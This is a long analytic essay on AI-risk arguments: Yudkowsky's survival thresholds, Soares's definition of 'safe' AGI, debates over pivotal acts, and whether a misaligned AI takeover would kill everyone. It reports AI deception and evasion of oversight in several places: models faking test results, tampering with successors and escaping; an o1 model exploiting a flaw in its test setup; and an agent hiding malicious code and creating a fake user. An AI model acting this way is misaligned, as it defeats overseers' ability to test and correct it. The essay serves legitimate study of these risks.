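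He gave no argument for the claim in remark −2, but other parts of the list give it some support. On his account, an AI with almost any wrong goal has reason to remove the people who might interfere with it, so few AIs would kill a moderate number of people and stop. His comparison with ReLUs suggests a similar jump in methods, from ones that hardly work to one that works nearly every time. Also, to have even a 50% chance of surviving the first critical try, developers would need to foresee most of what could go wrong, and anyone who understood the subject that well might not find the rest very hard.

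However, the remaining progress looks large in Yudkowsky's own unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 53, which is 5.7 bits. Going from 5% to 95% takes the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, or 8.5 bits. Most of the improvement between 0.1% and 95% therefore comes after 5%, where Yudkowsky expected only slightly more effort to be needed. Bits measure how much the odds improve, not how much work that takes, so he could still be right, but each bit would have to take far less work once extinction was no longer nearly certain.

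The length of the list is another difficulty for the claim. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, put the number of technical difficulties on it at about twenty. Suppose developers must overcome all twenty, and that success with one makes success with the others neither more nor less likely. If s is the chance of overcoming each:

P(survival) = s²⁰

In this example, escaping near-certain death is easier than reaching a 95% chance of survival. With s at 80%, the chance of survival is about 1%. Raising s to 95% brings it to 36%. For survival to reach 95%, s must be about 99.7%, so the chance of failing at each difficulty has to fall from 5% to roughly a twentieth of that.

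The claim is more plausible if one idea deals with most of the twenty at once. Yudkowsky's remarks on this are mixed. The textbook from the future contains simple ideas that work, but in point 22 he wrote that alignment has no simple core like the one he saw behind general intelligence. He was mainly arguing there that training will not find such a core by itself, so people might still find simple methods. That possibility is no reason to think a single method would solve nearly everything.

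Makers also need evidence before they can call their AI safe, and the list gives many reasons why evidence is scarce. Problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence, and an AI may behave well to deceive the people testing it. A company could have a harmless AI and still be no more than 60% sure that it is harmless. Raising that confidence to 95% might be very hard even if the AI itself needed no further work.

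In April 2026, a writer called lc posted a reappraisal of the list, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, on the forum LessWrong, and commenters raised a similar point. One argued that the AI company Anthropic could justify less and less confidence in its models' alignment, because its methods for detecting hidden aims relied substantially on the models being unable to hide them, and the models were gaining that ability. Another imagined a series of models that each seemed fairly harmless, until one only slightly more capable than the last faked its results in every test, tampered with the training of its successors and escaped. If progress looks like that, developers may believe the risk is far below 5% when it is not.

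The clearest refutation of Yudkowsky's claim would be a long period in which developers had good reason to put the risk from a pivotal AI at, say, 40%, and kept trying to lower that risk but failed. An AI that killed many people and then stopped would be evidence against the claim's underlying assumption that outcomes are all-or-nothing. Neither test is possible until someone has built an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, so for now the claim rests on intuition about what the solution to alignment will be like.

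### Is it safe to accept a risk of just under 50%?

One commenter under the list objected that Yudkowsky had put the world at greater risk by saying he would take a pivotal AI with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. The commenter thought much of the remaining danger came from people who might make desperate and unsafe moves with AGI to head off somebody else's project. The commenter guessed that about 15% of the teams developing AGI, weighted by their chance of success, would destroy the world more or less at once, but didn't think a figure of 90% or higher, which they took to be Yudkowsky's, was crazy. They granted that someone who believed the higher figure might reasonably accept the 50% limit, but thought that announcing the limit might still encourage more people to act alone.

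The two percentages lead to very different decisions about an AI like Gamble. Let r be the chance that everyone dies if its makers leave it switched off. Assuming that a successful pivotal act removes the remaining risk, switching Gamble on improves the chance of survival only if r is above 40%. Doing so cuts the chance of extinction by more than half if r is 99%, but nearly triples it if r is 15%. Several teams might each believe that r was high because the others were reckless, which would give each a reason to be reckless too.

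Another participant asked how much extra risk-taking the commenter expected if prominent people in AI safety declared such intentions, given that military and economic pressures would push developers to hurry anyway. The objection depends on the answer, because if the race would be just as fierce without any talk of pivotal acts, Yudkowsky's offer did little harm.

His claim about the 5% may not meet the objection. Given enough time, makers who could reach 5% with slightly more effort would have no reason to launch at 40%. But he also expected them to have competitors a few months behind, so they may not have time for even a small amount of further work, and under the 50% limit they should go ahead.

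### What Yudkowsky gave up in point 24

In point 24 Yudkowsky judged the two main approaches to alignment unworkable. The first, a sovereign that carries out humanity's CEV, corresponds roughly to his aim in 2004, and the second, a corrigible AGI, to the Task AGI of MIRI's 2017 plan.

He objected to the sovereign because he thought human values were too complicated for anyone to teach to an AI on the first try, whatever data and learning method they used. He objected to corrigibility because he thought it went against the way a capable mind reasons. He compared making an AI corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps the general rules, and then getting it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might answer 555 in the cases it had seen, but he expected the exception to break on very different problems. He still considered corrigibility less hopeless than CEV.

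He thus lowered the standard when he saw no way to meet it. In 2017 MIRI had postponed CEV in favour of something it hoped people could build first. By June 2022 Yudkowsky had no approach that he expected to work, so he described only the result he wanted and said he would accept any method of achieving it. The result he described did not include a good long-run future, though he did not say he had stopped wanting one. Soares took up the larger goal again that October.

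Christiano thought Yudkowsky's verdict on corrigibility went well beyond the evidence. Yudkowsky had cited MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down. Christiano replied that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. He concluded that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, that it might be very hard, and that they might fail even if it is easy.

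By April 2026, lc could compare the argument with working AI agents, which took on large numbers of limited tasks, let users change their instructions, and followed the new ones. The agents could also understand the theoretical reasons for resisting such changes. A commenter answered that it was too early to tell, because the systems were not yet very coherent and would probably become less corrigible as they became more coherent. Compliance in ordinary work is weak evidence about an AI that could win a conflict with its operators, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. But it does suggest that an AI can understand why it might resist correction without generally acting on that understanding.

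### Does a successful AI have to perform a pivotal act?

In his reply to the list, Christiano agreed that AI could well end in permanent human disempowerment, and even that people who think the situation looks doomed should try to maximise their log odds of success. He did not propose a different standard of survival, but he rejected the usefulness condition, calling the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He argued that an aligned AI can reduce the danger in several smaller ways, such as speeding up alignment research or showing convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. It can also use up what he called free energy, the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have exploited to grow explosively.

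On this view, a wide range of AIs falls between Sponge and Gamble. Suppose an AI doubles the speed of alignment research for two years and does nothing else. By Yudkowsky's account, it is still a Sponge, because a competitor still destroys the world. Christiano's account is that it makes the next AI safer, and that many such contributions might add up to survival even if none is decisive.

Christiano also thought pivotal acts were a bad plan in their own right. Many of Yudkowsky's examples require an AI company to acquire overwhelming force and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same force would let the company dictate a new world order. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expected them to respond more strongly than Yudkowsky did. He granted that persuading governments through ordinary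 politics to restrict computers would be an unusual success, but he put its chances well above the total probability Yudkowsky gave to human survival.

A commenter on the list raised a similar challenge, proposing that developers deploy AI in small steps, gradually raising the stakes and using each AI to help supervise the next. Yudkowsky asked what such an AI would do before Facebook AI Research destroyed the world six months later. The commenter suggested alignment research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. In the list, Yudkowsky had already dismissed a milder proposal of this kind, that a language model could improve public debate by supplying scientific arguments on Twitter. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from destroying the world.

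Another commenter thought a decisive act need not be an attack. An aligned AGI with a head start could develop much better technology, expand into space too fast for any later AI to catch up, and build defences against germs, nuclear weapons and robots, without violating any country's territory. This would meet the usefulness condition while avoiding some of Christiano's political objections. But the AI would have to be extremely powerful, so people would still have to solve the hard version of alignment first.

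Mowshowitz accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument but saw no reason to be confident about the deadline. Yudkowsky had written that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Mowshowitz thought the leaders might have some insight or practical skill that the others could neither steal nor reproduce quickly, and noted that people could have made many past inventions long before they did. A longer lead would leave time for weaker measures to work. He also thought there might be a pivotal act much easier than destroying the world's AI chips. He wouldn't publish one if he thought of it, so he didn't take the lack of public examples as strong evidence against this.

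Christiano's alternative depends on how much useful work AI can do before it becomes dangerous. He expected AI to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it could double the pace of AI research. He also expected that people could check the work, because in almost every field verifying a result is much easier than producing it. Yudkowsky had written in point 30 that nobody could check a plan good enough to save the world. He argued that an AI whose every move people can understand in advance is weaker than they are in that field.

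Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but accused him of treating this as if it meant that nobody can learn anything from experiments beforehand. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot from smaller failures. But he also thought AI products might be profitable without anyone having solved alignment, so nothing would force companies to solve it before they went further. He concluded that having to succeed on the first critical try made the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

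Four years later, lc judged that events had fit Christiano's views better. Companies were training AI on many short tasks and combining these abilities in larger projects with human oversight, much as he had predicted. They could also train models for safety work, such as reviewing records of other models' behaviour and catching those that cheated on their tasks. Some commenters on the reappraisal disagreed about the value of this work. One argued that the models were much better at software engineering than at the conceptual research that alignment requires, and that nobody knew how to improve them greatly at one without improving them at everything else. Another cited recent results in automated safety research, but the first did not consider these typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

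A problem of timing also came up in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Plans to use AI as a defence against more dangerous AI need systems that can do research on their own but are not yet much more competent than people. One participant thought that even if progress was gradual up to that point, developers might struggle to stop there. If they go straight past it, the AI that was meant to help with alignment is the one they have to align on the first critical try.

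lc also doubted Yudkowsky's claim in point 4 that people can't simply decide not to build AGI. Training the leading models had become so expensive, and required the cooperation of so many people, that governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that powerful actors could delay AGI, only that they could put it off for good without halting progress in computer hardware and software everywhere. In the list he treated such a halt as an unlikely exception, though MIRI would later ask for one.

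## October 2022: Nate Soares on survival as a step towards a larger goal

In June 2022, Yudkowsky described the minimum he would accept from alignment but did not say what should come afterwards. Four months later, Soares adopted one of Yudkowsky's thresholds and explained how it fitted into a more ambitious aim.

In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (7 October 2022), Soares counted an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carried at most a 50% risk of killing over a billion people. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea and quoted his passage about survivors. The definition does not require certainty or proof. Soares doubted that people could prove much about such systems, and said it was a common misconception that proofs had ever been a key part of MIRI's strategy.

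Soares wrote the post because people kept describing him as an AI safety researcher. He thought the word "safety" led some of them to suppose that humanity would win if somebody built a harmless but useless AGI, and others to suppose that safety meant never taking any risk. He replied to the first group that an AI has to be "safe and relevant", which for him, as for Yudkowsky, meant capable of a pivotal act. He replied to the second that engineers do not normally treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else.

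Soares's own goal was to use AI for "long-term near-optimal outcomes", without slaughtering everybody as a side effect. He considered safety only a "proxy goal". He still expected humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI, and he wanted researchers to publish less and do less work on making AI more capable. But like MIRI in 2017, he saw survival as something people need in order to have time to pursue the larger goal.

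### A circuit that is right 51% of the time

One commenter asked whether Soares would release an AI with a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing at least hundreds of millions, and compared AI researchers to Stalin. Other readers answered that he had no such plan. Soares had argued, using an analogy from computing, that anyone who met the threshold with an AGI able to end the acute risk period would have solved most of the alignment problem and could then easily make the risk much smaller. Yudkowsky had said much the same about getting the risk below 5%.

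A probabilistic circuit makes some of its steps at random, so it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time. One can run it n times and take the majority answer. For large n:

P(majority is right) ≈ Φ(0.02 × √n)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. After 1,001 runs the majority is right about 74% of the time, and after about 13,500 runs it is right 99% of the time. A circuit that does slightly better than a coin toss can therefore be made reliable by running it enough times and taking the majority answer.

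The method works only if people can survive the wrong answers. If people deployed ten AGIs one after another, each with an independent 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 0.1%, far worse than the odds with one. The method also needs a circuit that is right more than half the time. At exactly 50%, which Soares's definition allows, a majority vote is no more reliable than a single run, and at 49% extra runs make the result less reliable.

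Perhaps the makers could hold the vote before anything happened, by asking many copies of the AGI for a plan and following only the advice that most of them gave. That would help if the copies made different mistakes. A commenter raised almost this question by asking whether, if two such AGIs ran in parallel universes with minor random differences, there would be only a 25% chance that both killed more than a billion people.

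The chance that both AGIs kill everyone depends on where the 50% comes from. Another commenter had objected that a 50% chance of killing everyone "isn't a thing", because an AI would preserve either nearly all of humanity or nobody. A third replied that the outcome might depend on the random numbers used to start training, half of which lead to an AGI that spares everyone and half to one that spares no one. In that case the two universes are independent, and 25% is correct. If the 50% instead expresses doubt about whether a training method works at all, then both AGIs are safe or both are lethal, the chance that both kill is close to 50%, and a thousand copies would all vote the same way.

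The same commenter asked whether the probability was Soares's own or that of somebody who knew as much as anyone practically could about the AGI. Soares's definition leaves this open. If the makers put the risk at 10% and a better-informed outsider puts it at 90%, the AGI is safe by the makers' estimate but not by the outsider's.

The example of the random starting numbers suits Soares's argument best, because the makers could train several AGIs and test each one before deploying it. If a test passed every good AGI and caught nine out of ten bad ones, the risk from an AGI that passed would fall from 50% to about 9%. A second, equally good test with independent errors would reduce it to about 1%. With such tests, further progress would be easy. However, a capable AGI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people are testing it, so finding a test it cannot fool is a large part of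 the problem that Soares treated as already solved.

He wrote only that making an AGI safe was "a bit like" finding such a circuit. He may have meant that the first method that works at all is hard to find, and that improving it would be ordinary engineering. That could well be true, but the mathematics for making a weak circuit reliable gives little reason to believe it.

### How much could survivors still lose?

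A second essay from the same year, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, shows why Soares thought of survival as a proxy. Bensinger expanded it from a shorter draft by Soares and supplied most of its categories. He asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven groups:

- Strong utopia: people achieve at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- Weak utopia: they lose more than 5% of it, but the result is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans, whose lives are more satisfying than ours and contain far less pointless misfortune.
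- Pretty good: worse than that, but at least as good as filling the universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious meh: worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience in it.
- Unconscious meh: the same with little or no consciousness, for example a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles.
- Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe.
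- Strong dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

Soares then gave rough odds for each group in four scenarios, warning that he had not calculated them from any model. In the first, people solve every problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never develop advanced AI or greatly increase human intelligence. In the third, aliens who have aligned their own superintelligence take over, and in the fourth, people build a misaligned one. He gave separate odds for a luckier version of the second scenario, in which no aliens or alien AI ever overpower humanity. As percentages:

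| Scenario | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | ~100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans without superintelligence | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| The same, if nobody overpowers them | 14 | 68 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
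| Misaligned superintelligence | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 |

He gave strong dystopia almost no chance in any scenario. The first row is true almost by definition, since its scenario assumes that people have solved all the relevant problems.

The two rows about humans without superintelligence differ so much because Soares put the odds at 4 to 1 that aliens, or an AI built by aliens, would eventually overpower them. He reasoned that if intelligent life arises easily, expansionist species will take most of the universe's resources and prevent later species from evolving. Any species that exists should therefore find that it arrived early, as humanity seems to have done. On this argument, the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, but humanity would eventually meet them and, without superintelligence, would be too weak to resist them.

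The luckier version is the closest to a world that meets the survival-level criterion and goes no further. People are alive and in charge of their own affairs, and Soares gave them an 82% chance of some kind of utopia. He rejected the common view that humans left to themselves tend to create dystopias or kill themselves off. But he gave them only a 14% chance of strong utopia, and he guessed that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than using it well. Two orders of magnitude would mean losing 99% of the value, but a person who judged only by survival would still count that future as a complete success.

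The estimate depends heavily on what one counts as valuable. Most of the value that Soares feared losing lies in distant galaxies and in minds far beyond present human ones. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive now could think that weak utopia contains nearly everything worth having. When readers asked what "value" meant, one answer was to use their own idea of the good, with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a rough stand-in.

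Survival doesn't rank these futures correctly, because Soares's categories make some futures with survivors worse than extinction. People might survive in a weak dystopia, which he defines as worse than an empty universe, while a universe of squiggles is no worse than an empty one. He thought such dystopias unlikely. He expected a misaligned superintelligence to lead to waste rather than suffering, with a 90% chance of a future that contained hardly any consciousness.

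In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) also holds that survival does not guarantee a near-ideal future. One essay in the series, *No Easy Eutopia*, considers the case where a future's value is the product of several factors. If there are five, such as how people treat animals and digital minds, and humanity gets 80% of the way on each, the future has only about a third of its potential value. Soares placed most of his hope of avoiding such losses in superintelligence, which he thought could help people work out what the future should be like.

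Soares distinguished two alignment problems. The "easy" one is to aim an AGI at a task that stops dangerous AGI from spreading. The "hard" one is to aim it at any task at all, including open-ended ones that nobody can state precisely. He thought a fully aligned AI would not have to make every decision afterwards, and might set up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to humans.

### Do safety and the larger goal conflict?

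A commenter on the 7 October post agreed that people shouldn't confuse a proxy with a goal, but had trouble thinking of cases where the two conflict. The commenter argued that anyone who had made AI safe would find it easier to bring about a good future, and could start campaigning for one then. The commenter added that safety appeals to people with very different moral views, who would immediately disagree about what a great future looks like.

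The commenter then thought of an exception, permanent surveillance that prevents anyone from ever developing advanced AI. Another reader suggested economic stagnation. Both would keep people safe from AI but prevent most of what Soares hoped for. Survival and the larger goal therefore conflict when such measures are permanent. Soares supported delaying AGI because a temporary halt serves both goals if people use the time well.

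Someone else objected to weighing risks against benefits at all, because the two seldom fall on the same people. A coal miner, for example, risks his lungs for coal that goes to the mine owner. Soares had attacked precaution that continues even when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but he hadn't considered who would weigh them. If there were a 50% chance of a billion deaths, the makers would have consulted almost none of the people at risk.

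### Should one group perform a pivotal act?

Another commenter, aogara, rejected the plan behind the usefulness condition. aogara wanted several layers of protection, including monitoring and careful deployment, instead of an AI that performs a pivotal act, and described safety as "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes". The comment referred to Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had argued against pivotal acts earlier in 2022.

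Critch's main objection, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, was that planning such an act does harm long before anyone performs it. If a laboratory intends to use AGI to shut down all its rivals, they will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to carry out pivotal acts of their own. The laboratory must also recruit people willing to violate other companies' property rights and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

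In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed that humanity needed a large change of course, but wanted many institutions to bring it about together. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices would disable any hardware that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process", in Critch's terms, if various states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He thought attempting the process was safer and more practical than a plan by one laboratory, though he did not predict that the states and companies would manage to coordinate.

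Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and that vague proposals only sound gentler. Another commenter suspected that the emitters would amount to missiles, and asked what would happen when the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. As these questions show, an act does not become peaceful when it is spread over many institutions. They leave open Critch's point about fear between laboratories, which a jointly agreed system might still reduce.

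A reader called John complained that Critch had not shown a unilateral act to be harder than getting all the major governments to do it jointly. Critch replied that John was again looking at the act without the intentions that led up to it. Each was right about what the other had left out, and a fair comparison would weigh the panic that a plan for a unilateral act would cause, whether secret or open, against the chance that governments never agree.

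Bensinger answered Critch at greater length. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because humanity might need one and would then be unprepared. He also argued that a project that refuses to act is safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster, but that someone else's project may still cause one. He compared this to the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but led to much more harm from the lack of testing. A participant in the same discussion gave planned pivotal acts only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and thought the concept led people to overlook small changes that might add up.

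Bensinger's favourite act was less destructive than burning chips. An AGI would help people make fast-running emulations of human minds, as in Yudkowsky's brain-scanning example. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers would then watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary. Aogara found this much more reasonable, but doubted that it would be possible in time, because emulation would probably require experiments on human brains that early AGIs would not have access to.

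Others asked whether emulated people would be trustworthy. In 2018 Yudkowsky had said of the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman that he was "pretty much okay with somebody giving them the keys to the universe", because he expected them to hand the keys back. Some readers find this obvious, while others think it ignores how power corrupts. One reply was that corruption would matter less if the copies were of many different people rather than one.

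In the comments on Soares's post, Bensinger compared the situation to a fire that people should put out before asking for everyone's views, provided that "the fire" means only the threat of near-term extinction and not every urgent problem. He said it would eventually be possible to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, and asked aogara what would prevent that. Aogara expected governments and companies to continue to have stronger AIs than any individual, which would let them contain a rogue AI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. Aogara cited effective controls on nuclear weapons and advanced chips as evidence that governments could act competently, but was willing to reconsider dramatic acts if a single laboratory seemed about to invent an AGI that could destroy the world.

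The central question in this exchange is whether a defender with a stronger AI can reliably stop an attacker with a weaker one. If so, many institutions can share the work and correct each other's mistakes. If a single small AGI can kill everyone before anyone reacts, somebody has to stop every such AGI from existing, and Bensinger's search for the least destructive way to do so makes sense. He thought existing technology couldn't enforce a lasting worldwide ban, which left early AGI or some other new technology. Another reader thought a unilateral act was about as impossible as full alignment, and feared that an overconfident team would attempt one because a rival was close behind, and end the world.

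### Safety, alignment and "notkilleveryoneism"

Soares preferred the word "alignment" to "safety", but he noticed that its meaning was shifting too and thought he might soon need another word. A commenter gave the example of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions. OpenAI presented this training as alignment, but the commenter thought it did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

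The meaning of "safety" had shifted in the same way earlier. In a discussion on LessWrong around the end of 2022, one participant recalled that researchers had said "AI safety" when they meant safety from existential catastrophe. The milder phrase helped them gain mainstream acceptance, but outsiders then applied it to things like self-driving cars, so the field switched to "alignment". Another participant said that people in the industry were by then using "alignment" to mean making a model more knowledgeable or better at what its customers wanted.

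Researchers had never agreed on what "alignment" meant. One maintained that it had originally covered a wide range of work on good outcomes from AI, as it did on Arbital, and that Christiano had later narrowed it to getting an AI to try to do what people want. Christiano agreed that some people had used it broadly but denied that it had ever clearly had that meaning. He switched to "intent alignment" for his own, narrower meaning.

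Bensinger was content with "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better term, but he warned that many people wrongly think "existential" refers only to extinction. Somebody else proposed "doom", which would include extinction, a permanent loss of potential and fates worse than death.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion had also wanted to give the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, a blunter name, some pronounceable version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum". "AI notkilleveryoneism" was the form that caught on. Zvi Mowshowitz was using it in his newsletter by 2023 and still used it in 2025, when an account on X was also posting as AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes.

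The name "notkilleveryoneism" has the advantage that no company can claim to have achieved it by making its chatbot more polite. But by Soares's reasoning it is an even worse name than "safety", because it describes only the proxy, which even a sponge satisfies by killing no one. A commenter under his post had already defended this kind of narrowness for public use. The commenter argued that everyone wants AI to have good results and most researchers need no encouragement to make it more powerful, so telling them to aim for near-optimal outcomes won't change what they do.

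## Takeovers that leave survivors: do survival and human control come apart?

In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that any survivors at all would mean somebody had solved alignment. Survival is a reliable test of alignment only if an AI that escapes human control would kill everyone. If an AI might take over and leave people alive, humanity could pass this test despite permanently losing control of its future. Here a takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

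Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave nobody alive. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also consider takeover a serious danger, but think there is a fair chance that many people would survive it.

### Why would an indifferent AI kill everyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considered an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. His first reason for expecting it to kill them was that living things contain energy it could use. The AI could get far more from the Sun, but it could use both, and any source that yields more energy than collecting it takes is worth using. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors and ignored the Earth, the Earth would freeze anyway. Extra energy early on would also let it set out for distant galaxies sooner and reach a few more before the expansion of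 the universe carried them out of range.

His second reason was that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first. He thought an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them forever.

People sometimes point out that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answered that humans can't yet turn a cow's atoms into something they would rather have. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too. But its concern for people would have to last as it became more intelligent and examined its own values, and Soares considered producing even a tiny amount of such concern "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

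In September 2024 Yudkowsky answered people who expected AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. His argument, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, starts from the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. With R for the Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun:

share = πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

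An AI that surrounded the Sun to collect its energy, but left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he will not give someone $77 merely because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky also did not expect people to earn their sunlight through trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country saves an hour of work out of 26 by trading hot dog buns for hot dogs, and its less productive neighbour saves 5 hours out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It does not show that the less productive side can always earn enough to survive, and a superintelligence could probably make more from the sunlight than people could offer for it.

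The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky pointed to a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, used it to start the software, and made the software output the answer. He thought training on ever harder problems produces this kind of persistence, and that companies would replace an easygoing AI with a more profitable one. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it.

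Yudkowsky limited his conclusion to superintelligences that "don't care about you". In his analogy, Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Soares was also writing only about an indifferent AI, and said so repeatedly when readers raised other cases. If they are right, indifference is fatal, but showing that a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent takes a separate argument.

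### How much would it cost to let people live?

Christiano replied under Soares's post that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance at "more like a 50% than a 99%". He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people.

Christiano expected that sparing people would mainly delay the AI. An AI that builds factories as fast as it can will ruin the climate and kill a lot of people by accident. He estimated that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by something closer to a month than a year. If the AI expects to use its resources for ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time, which is within his range.

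The AI could also save people without saving the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky himself noted that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts:

(8 × 10¹¹ W) / (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

For Arnault, that would be less than a twentieth of a cent. The figure covers only the energy human bodies use. Growing food the ordinary way takes far more sunlight, but even a thousand times as much would be less than 50 cents to him.

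One commenter argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human and still use few resources compared with what the humans themselves consumed. If so, the risk of people building a rival gives a powerful AI little reason to kill them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky thinks this makes no difference, because an AI with no interest in people won't give up anything to keep them alive. Christiano argues that because so little is at stake, even a very slight preference about whether people live or die will matter more to the AI than the value of their atoms.

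### Would an AI have a reason to pay?

A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thought people would gladly spend much more than that on things they care about only a little, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expected an AI's preferences to form as messily as human ones. He could think of many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, though it might also come to dislike people slightly.

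Other agents might also give the AI reasons to spare people. An AI that thinks it has beaten its makers cannot be certain that it isn't in a simulation. Another civilisation might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. If sparing people takes a billionth of the universe's resources, even a small chance of such a reward could be worth it. Christiano also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). On this theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose, and so give a little help to what they value in the hope that they will do the same for what it values.

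Soares said that ECL had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it. He had argued before that somebody still has to give the AI something in return, and that beings elsewhere could use their resources for countless other things. He accepted that an AI might plausibly store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he didn't think people meant this when they asked why an AI would kill them. Another commenter thought that counting on helpful aliens meant giving up, and was not "a very dignified way to go down".

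Soares replied more directly to the idea that an AI might care a little about humans. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about "something kinda like humans", but it might then replace real humans with a version it liked better. Similarly, people who decide to preserve nature may also want to end the suffering of wild animals, which would require changing nature deeply. Soares counted replacing humanity with an improved copy as killing everyone.

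Another commenter suggested a motive that would avoid this problem. An AI shaped by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of whoever already exists, without caring about humans in particular. It would leave existing humans alone, but it would do the same for octopus people, and it would not create humans if there were none. This seems possible, since many humans have a similar attitude. The commenter expected this motive to last if the AI designed its successors with care, but this relied on a guess about how AIs with messy values would behave.

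Current AI systems provide evidence for both sides. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that in November 2026 the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil still disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that most current ones seem nice. That month Christiano told an audience in Toronto about an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude, a case Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done and created a fake user to support it.

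That agent was willing to deceive people who were in the way of its task. This is worrying evidence about how an AI might behave while it still has to struggle for power, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI that had already won would spend a trillionth of its resources on people.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt set out his own view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He defined a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they got it through deals with humans that the AIs largely kept. His definition of death included altering someone's mind without consent so thoroughly that they became a different person. It did not include uploading people to computers if they would accept it on reflection. He defined extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover.

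He described three routes to mass death:

- The AIs kill people to win power or keep it. Failed attempts along the way might kill many people too.
- After winning, they expand their industry until the Earth is uninhabitable. They might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials.
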